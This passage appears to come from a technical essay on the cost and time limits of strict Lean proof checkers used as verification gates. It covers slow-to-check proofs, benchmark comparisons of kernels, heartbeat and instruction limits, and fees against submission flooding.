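The strictest checkers are too slow for training. Xin and colleagues ran three checkers on 1,000 requests that users had sent to AXLE. AXLE's checker looks for `sorry`, unapproved axioms and altered statements, but it does not verify that everything in Lean's list of theorems has passed the kernel. Its median time was 0.97 seconds, compared with 10.1 seconds for SafeVerify, which replays the proofs through the kernel, and 95.7 seconds for Comparator.

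At the rates measured on a 16-core machine, AXLE's checker would need about 40 minutes to check a training batch of 1,024 proofs, while Comparator would need 11 hours. But Comparator took only about two and a half minutes on average to check a single proof, which would cost less than a cent even if each request used four cores throughout.

A gate can run AXLE's quick check first and use Comparator only on the proofs that pass. Comparator reached a verdict on 938 of the requests within its time limit, and AXLE's checker gave the same verdict every time. Both tools rejected 880 of those requests, so the gate would have needed Comparator for only 58. Running the quick check first doesn't weaken the gate, because Comparator still checks every proof that the gate accepts.

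Strict checks remain practical for larger projects. In *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (2026), an AI system formalised results about a new optimisation method in 7,384 lines of Lean. Lean accepted the project in 155 seconds, and Comparator certified its ten main theorems.

The training figures support the objection that the final check is the wrong step to measure, because idle accelerators can add to the computing resources used by failed attempts. But the final check still takes little computation. In the opening example, a strict check of two and a half minutes would add only about 0.2% to the 23 CPU-hours Lean had already used.

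This division of costs depends on senders testing their proofs before submitting them. If a public gate accepts unlimited submissions, a sender can have it check all 8,192 attempts at the operator's expense. A fee per submission or a limit on each sender's attempts would shift that cost back to the sender.

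## Time limits and proofs that are very slow to check

A public gate needs a time limit for each check. Lean's kernel checks most theorems in milliseconds, but it can take 14 seconds to check a valid proof of only 110 KB. The sender chooses the proof, so the gate's operator can't plan only for the average checking time.

### Why short proofs can be slow

When the kernel checks whether two expressions are equal by computation, it can compare them part by part or start by unfolding a function. Both methods give the right answer, but one may take a few steps and the other billions.

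Suppose the function `slow` takes a billion steps to compute, and `first` returns the first of its two inputs and ignores the second.

- To compare `slow 20` with `slow (19 + 1)`, the kernel should look at the inputs. One addition shows that they are equal, and `slow` never has to run.
- To compare `first 0 (slow 20)` with `first 0 (slow 21)`, the kernel should unfold `first`, which leaves 0 on both sides. If it looks at the inputs first, it computes `slow` twice, finds two different numbers, and then has to unfold `first` anyway.

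In *A Lazy, Concurrent Convertibility Checker*, Courant and Leroy (2025) argue that any fixed rule for choosing the next step goes wrong on some proofs. They timed Rocq on several small comparisons, which these examples follow. In the table, `exp2 n` computes 2ⁿ using numbers built up one unit at a time, and `zero` returns 0 for every input.

| Comparison | Quick route | Rocq's time |
|---|---|---|
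| `exp2 15` and `exp2 (14 + 1)` | Compare the inputs | 0.00003 s |
| `zero (exp2 15)` and `zero (exp2 16)` | Unfold `zero` | 0.14 s |
| `(exp2 15, false)` and `(exp2 16, true)` | Compare the second parts | 0.000004 s |
| `(false, exp2 15)` and `(true, exp2 16)` | Compare the first parts | 0.61 s |

The last two comparisons differ only in the order of the parts. Rocq works from right to left, so in one case it immediately finds that `false` and `true` differ. In the other it first computes two large numbers, which takes more than 100,000 times as long.

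Courant and Leroy's own checker follows several routes at once, a few steps at a time, and stops when one of them gives an answer. It took at most 6 milliseconds on each of the four comparisons. But on two identical expressions with 30 nested function calls, it took 0.15 seconds, while Rocq took 0.00002 seconds. Courant and Leroy note that the size of the expressions gives no useful upper limit on checking time.

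Lean's kernel also compares inputs first. This saves time on Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "perf/args-before-unfold"*, which the official kernel finishes in 40 milliseconds, 32 of which are start-up time. It wastes time on Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "perf/discarded-argument"*, which takes 169 milliseconds even though its numbers are smaller, around 200 rather than 1,000. The wasted work grows with the square of the number, so the same proof with numbers around 2,000 would take about 14 seconds.

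Repetition can also make a proof slow to check. In Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "perf/app-lam"*, every level of an expression uses the level below it twice. The file stays small because it stores the shared part once, but a checker that doesn't save its earlier results does twice as much work at each level, so thirty levels would mean about a billion repetitions.

A checker can also copy too much. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "perf/beta-ladder"* supplies 2,000 inputs to a nested function, one after another. Rewriting the rest of the function after each input makes the checker copy about two million pieces, which it can avoid by keeping a list of the inputs. The official kernel takes 1.67 seconds on this test and nano-lean takes 3.4 milliseconds.

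### The proof that slowed to 84 seconds

The proof that slowed down with Lean 4.22 is about the set of squares of the numbers from 1 to 1,000. The theorem is that adding the number 1 to this set doesn't change it, which is true because 1 is already there. The script RexWang posted unfolds the definition of the set and calls `simp` once.

Another user found that the proof finishes immediately if Lean skips the kernel check, so the kernel accounts for nearly all of the 84 seconds. Probably `simp` leaves an equality that the kernel has to confirm by computing with the thousand squares, and newer versions do that computation less efficiently. Nobody in the thread confirmed this. Skipping the check would not work for a gate, because the gate relies on the kernel to verify the proof.

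Buzzard (2024), in *slow typechecking*, was surprised that a tactic could succeed quickly and yet produce a proof that the kernel was slow to check. Eric Wieser, another Lean user, guessed that the kernel may ignore the marks library authors use to show which definitions the elaborator should unfold readily. A tactic could then find a quick route that the kernel misses.

### The slowest tests in the Arena

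The official kernel checks Mathlib at about 2.9 MB per second, but it checks the 110.6 KB file `proj-applied-struct` at 7.9 KB per second, about 370 times slower. The table, calculated from the Lean Kernel Arena's results of 28 November 2026, compares the official kernel with three checkers that made no mistakes on the Arena's tests.

| Test | Size | Official kernel | nano-lean | gruszka | kefir |
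|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `proj-applied-struct` | 110.6 KB | 14.0 s | 1.2 ms | 2.8 ms | 4.3 ms |
| `unfold-before-literal` | 65.5 KB | 14.5 s | 2.6 s | 5.2 ms | 3.3 ms |
| `unfold-before-literal-fallback` | 65.6 KB | 14.5 s | 2.6 s | 3.6 s | 3.4 ms |
| `magma-list-pair-n21` | 595.4 KB | 18.6 s | 2.2 s | 3.1 s | 2.4 s |
| `magma-list-deep-n36` | 1.2 MB | 35.5 s | 0.43 s | 0.45 s | 0.41 s |
| Mathlib | 5.9 GB | 33.7 min | 63 s | 77 s | 5.7 min |

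The fastest checker on Mathlib isn't always the fastest on a difficult proof. On `unfold-before-literal`, nano-lean is only 5.5 times as fast as the official kernel, while gruszka is more than 2,700 times as fast. But on a variant of almost exactly the same size, gruszka is only 4 times as fast as the kernel. kefir checks both in about 3 milliseconds, although it takes over five times as long as nano-lean on Mathlib. Anyone choosing a checker for a gate should therefore test it on slow proofs as well as on a large library.

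File size is a poor predictor of checking time. The Arena has a second version of `magma-list-pair` that is also about 596 KB, but the official kernel checks it in 1.71 seconds, compared with 18.6 for the first. Invalid proofs can also be slow to check. The kernel accepts the valid proof `loop-unfolded-once` in half a second but takes 14.2 seconds to reject its invalid counterpart.

The official kernel and nanoda both exceed the Arena's time limit on two other files, of 24 KB and 32 KB. The Arena allows either verdict on these files. The development version of the official kernel accepts both.

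Many of these tests target a particular weakness, so they aren't a fair sample of the proofs that honest senders submit. Carneiro's 2023 list is better evidence about those proofs. Only 53 declarations in Mathlib took his checker more than a second.

### Heartbeats and other limits

Lean measures work in heartbeats and limits how many each declaration can use. According to Lean's documentation, one heartbeat in a user-set limit equals 1,000 of the heartbeats Lean counts internally. The default limit of 200,000 per declaration therefore allows about 200 million small memory allocations. Lean also limits recursion and memory, and a gate can add its own limits.

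| Limit | What it measures | Does it stop the kernel? | Same result on another machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats | Small memory allocations | Inside Lean, but not in external checkers | Normally, with the same versions of Lean and the library |
| Recursion depth | Nested steps during elaboration | No, though the kernel stops if it runs out of stack space | Normally |
| Memory | Bytes in use | Yes | Usually |
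| Clock time | Seconds | Yes, if the operating system enforces it | No |
| Instructions | Processor instructions executed | Yes, if the operating system enforces it | Very nearly |

Heartbeats apply to the kernel, but they can be a very loose limit on time. RexWang's script keeps the default setting, and the kernel still ran for 84 seconds, presumably spending most of that time on work that allocates little memory. The limit also takes effect only if the code calls a particular checking function often enough, as Ullrich explained in a forum thread.

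A gate that accepts source code has to enforce its limit from outside Lean, because one line in the script can raise or remove the heartbeat limit. Honest authors do this too, including in thousands of files in Anthropic's Fermat proof. Kocsis (2024), in *A question about Lean*, reached the default limit with a deeply nested proof for a project on algebraic equations and asked whether raising the limit was acceptable.

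Heartbeats are useful because they don't depend on the speed of the machine. With a limit in seconds, a proof can pass on a fast server and fail on a busy one, so a sender who tests it at home can't be sure of the result. But heartbeat limits can behave differently between versions of Lean. Qian (2024), in *maxHeartbeats issue when migrating from v4.13.0 to v4.14.0*, gave each test of a proof-search program 51,200 heartbeats. In the older version, the program caught a timeout and could move on to the next test, but in the newer one the same code stopped with an error. Robert (2025), in *maxHeartbeats ignored in some cases?*, raised the limit to a billion and still got an error about the default 200,000.

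Counting processor instructions, as the Arena does for its timings, gives nearly the same result on any machine and works for any checker. It is probably the best choice when senders should be able to predict a gate's verdicts.

Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "evmlean"* describes a stricter version of this idea. Evmlean is a Lean kernel that runs on the virtual machine of the Ethereum blockchain. The virtual machine meters every step of a computation, and anyone can repeat a check and get the same count. Evmlean gave no wrong verdicts in the Arena, but took between 51 and 603 times as long as the official kernel on the five performance tests it finished.

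### Limits in use and what they reject

| Where the limit applies | Limit | Known effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's default | 200,000 heartbeats per declaration | — |
| Qian's proof-search tests | 51,200 heartbeats per test | — |
| Training in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* | 15 s per proof | — |
| Milikic and colleagues' training | 60 s per proof | — |
| The same, with a shorter limit | 13 s per proof | Pass@1 after training was 2.6 percentage points lower |
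| h1 on Erdős problem 125 | — | All 16 attempts ended when Lean ran out of time |
| Comparator on 1,000 requests to AXLE | — | No verdict on 62 requests |
| Official kernel in the Arena | 40 s on several small tests, 68.7 min on Mathlib | None of 150 valid proofs lost |
| evmlean in the Arena | Fixed resource budget | 44 of 150 valid proofs lost |

Only the last two rows give the share of valid proofs that a limit rejected, and the Arena's tests are harder than ordinary submissions. To find that share for the other rows, someone would have to rerun the interrupted checks without a limit. Developers have little reason to do that, since most count a timeout as a failed attempt.

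Comparator accepted 58 of the 938 requests it finished. If the 62 it did not finish contained valid proofs at the same rate, a rough guess is that the time limit rejected about four valid proofs. The true number could be higher, because a long, correct proof may take more time to check than a failed attempt.

### Choosing a budget

A time limit caps the computing time a single submission can use. It never causes the gate to accept a false proof, but it does make the gate reject some valid ones. The gate should at least report proofs that time out as unfinished, so that the sender doesn't mistake a timeout for an error in the proof.

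If a gate used the official kernel and allowed 60 seconds plus one second for each megabyte of the exported file, every valid proof in the Arena would pass. Mathlib would be allowed 99 minutes and takes 34, and the slowest of the small tests takes 35.5 seconds. Checking a small file would take at most about 60 core-seconds, which costs less than a tenth of a cent at 5 cents per core-hour. RexWang's 84-second proof would fail unless its file were larger than 24 MB. Doubling the fixed part to 120 seconds would let it pass and raise the maximum cost for a small file to about 0.17 cents.

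Memory needs a limit as well. The official kernel uses 7.8 GB to check `magma-list-deep-n36`, according to the Lean Kernel Arena. The server that built the Fermat proof has 96 cores and 512 GB of memory, so it would run out of memory with about 65 of these checks running at once.

The time limit should apply to the whole submission, not to each lemma. If one lemma in 10,000 is too slow, a limit on each lemma rejects about 1% of proofs with 100 lemmas but 63% of proofs with 10,000. The Fermat proof, with more than 500,000 lemmas, would have almost no chance of passing. A limit on total time lets many quick lemmas make up for a slow one.

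A gate can lose fewer valid proofs by running several checkers in parallel. If it runs nano-lean, gruszka and kefir and accepts a proof once any two of them accept it, it finishes `unfold-before-literal` in about 5 milliseconds, while nano-lean alone needs 2.6 seconds. A false proof would still have to get past two checkers, but this protects less than requiring all three to agree, and it works only if the checkers don't share the same bugs.

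### Asking for a proof that fits

Advocates of a strict limit can answer that a sender whose proof exceeds it should supply a faster one. This is often reasonable. In Buzzard's case, a mathematician familiar with the problem said that moving one part into a separate definition had basically solved it.

Even `f 60 = 0`, whose one-word proof would take 36 years to check, has another proof that takes almost no time to check. A prover can show by induction that the function returns 0 however far it counts, and then apply this fact to 2⁶⁰. This proof is a few lines longer.

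An AI prover can learn to do this if it is given the gate's checker and time limit. It can test each proof before submitting it and treat a timeout as another failed attempt. This testing adds to the search cost, which may be worthwhile for a theorem that already cost $100 to prove, but is less so for one that cost a cent. The prover may also learn very little from a timeout, since the kernel doesn't report which step was slow.

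For some theorems, nobody knows a proof that can be checked within a short time limit. In the proof of the Kepler conjecture, for example, the project split the nonlinear inequalities into 23,000 pieces, and each piece still took an average of 13 minutes to check. A checker with a one-minute limit would reject most of that work.

The sender also can't change the theorem. If the kernel has to spend a long time evaluating definitions in the statement just to confirm that the statement makes sense, every proof of the theorem will be slow to check. The person who wrote the statement has to fix this.

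An unchanged proof can also start to exceed the time limit when the checker is updated. RexWang's proof would have passed a 60-second limit before Lean 4.22 and failed it afterwards. A gate's operators can reduce this problem by publishing the exact version of the checker and continuing to use it. They can't promise to do so indefinitely, because a soundness bug, such as the one behind the false Collatz proof, would force them to upgrade. They could then give older proofs a longer time limit, which would take very little extra computation.

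### Queues of slow submissions

A limit on each check doesn't limit the number of submissions. On a 96-core server with the official kernel, seven copies of `proj-applied-struct` per second would keep every core busy. Uploading them takes less than 0.8 MB per second, which an ordinary home connection can handle. The gate could keep a record of files it has already checked, but the sender could avoid a match by changing a name in each copy.

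Switching to nano-lean would make that file harmless, but an attacker could then send `unfold-before-literal`, and 36 copies per second would fill the server again. Invalid proofs can also take a long time to check, so the attacker doesn't need a correct one.

The server costs only $4.80 an hour at the prices used here, so the main harm is to honest senders, whose proofs wait in the queue. The server can check every submission for one second and move the unfinished ones to a separate queue, so that most ordinary proofs never wait behind a slow one. Quotas also help, as long as one person can't easily open thousands of accounts.

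Charging works even against someone with many accounts. Suppose the gate charges one cent per submission and allows a minute for each check. Keeping all 96 cores busy takes 5,760 submissions an hour, so an attacker would pay about $58 an hour to block a server that costs less than $5. The fee adds about 1% to the cost of a theorem that took $1.08 to prove, but nearly doubles the cost of one that took 1.1 cents. For easy theorems, the gate should therefore take the cent as a deposit and refund whatever the check doesn't use. A three-second check would then cost the sender about 0.004 cents.
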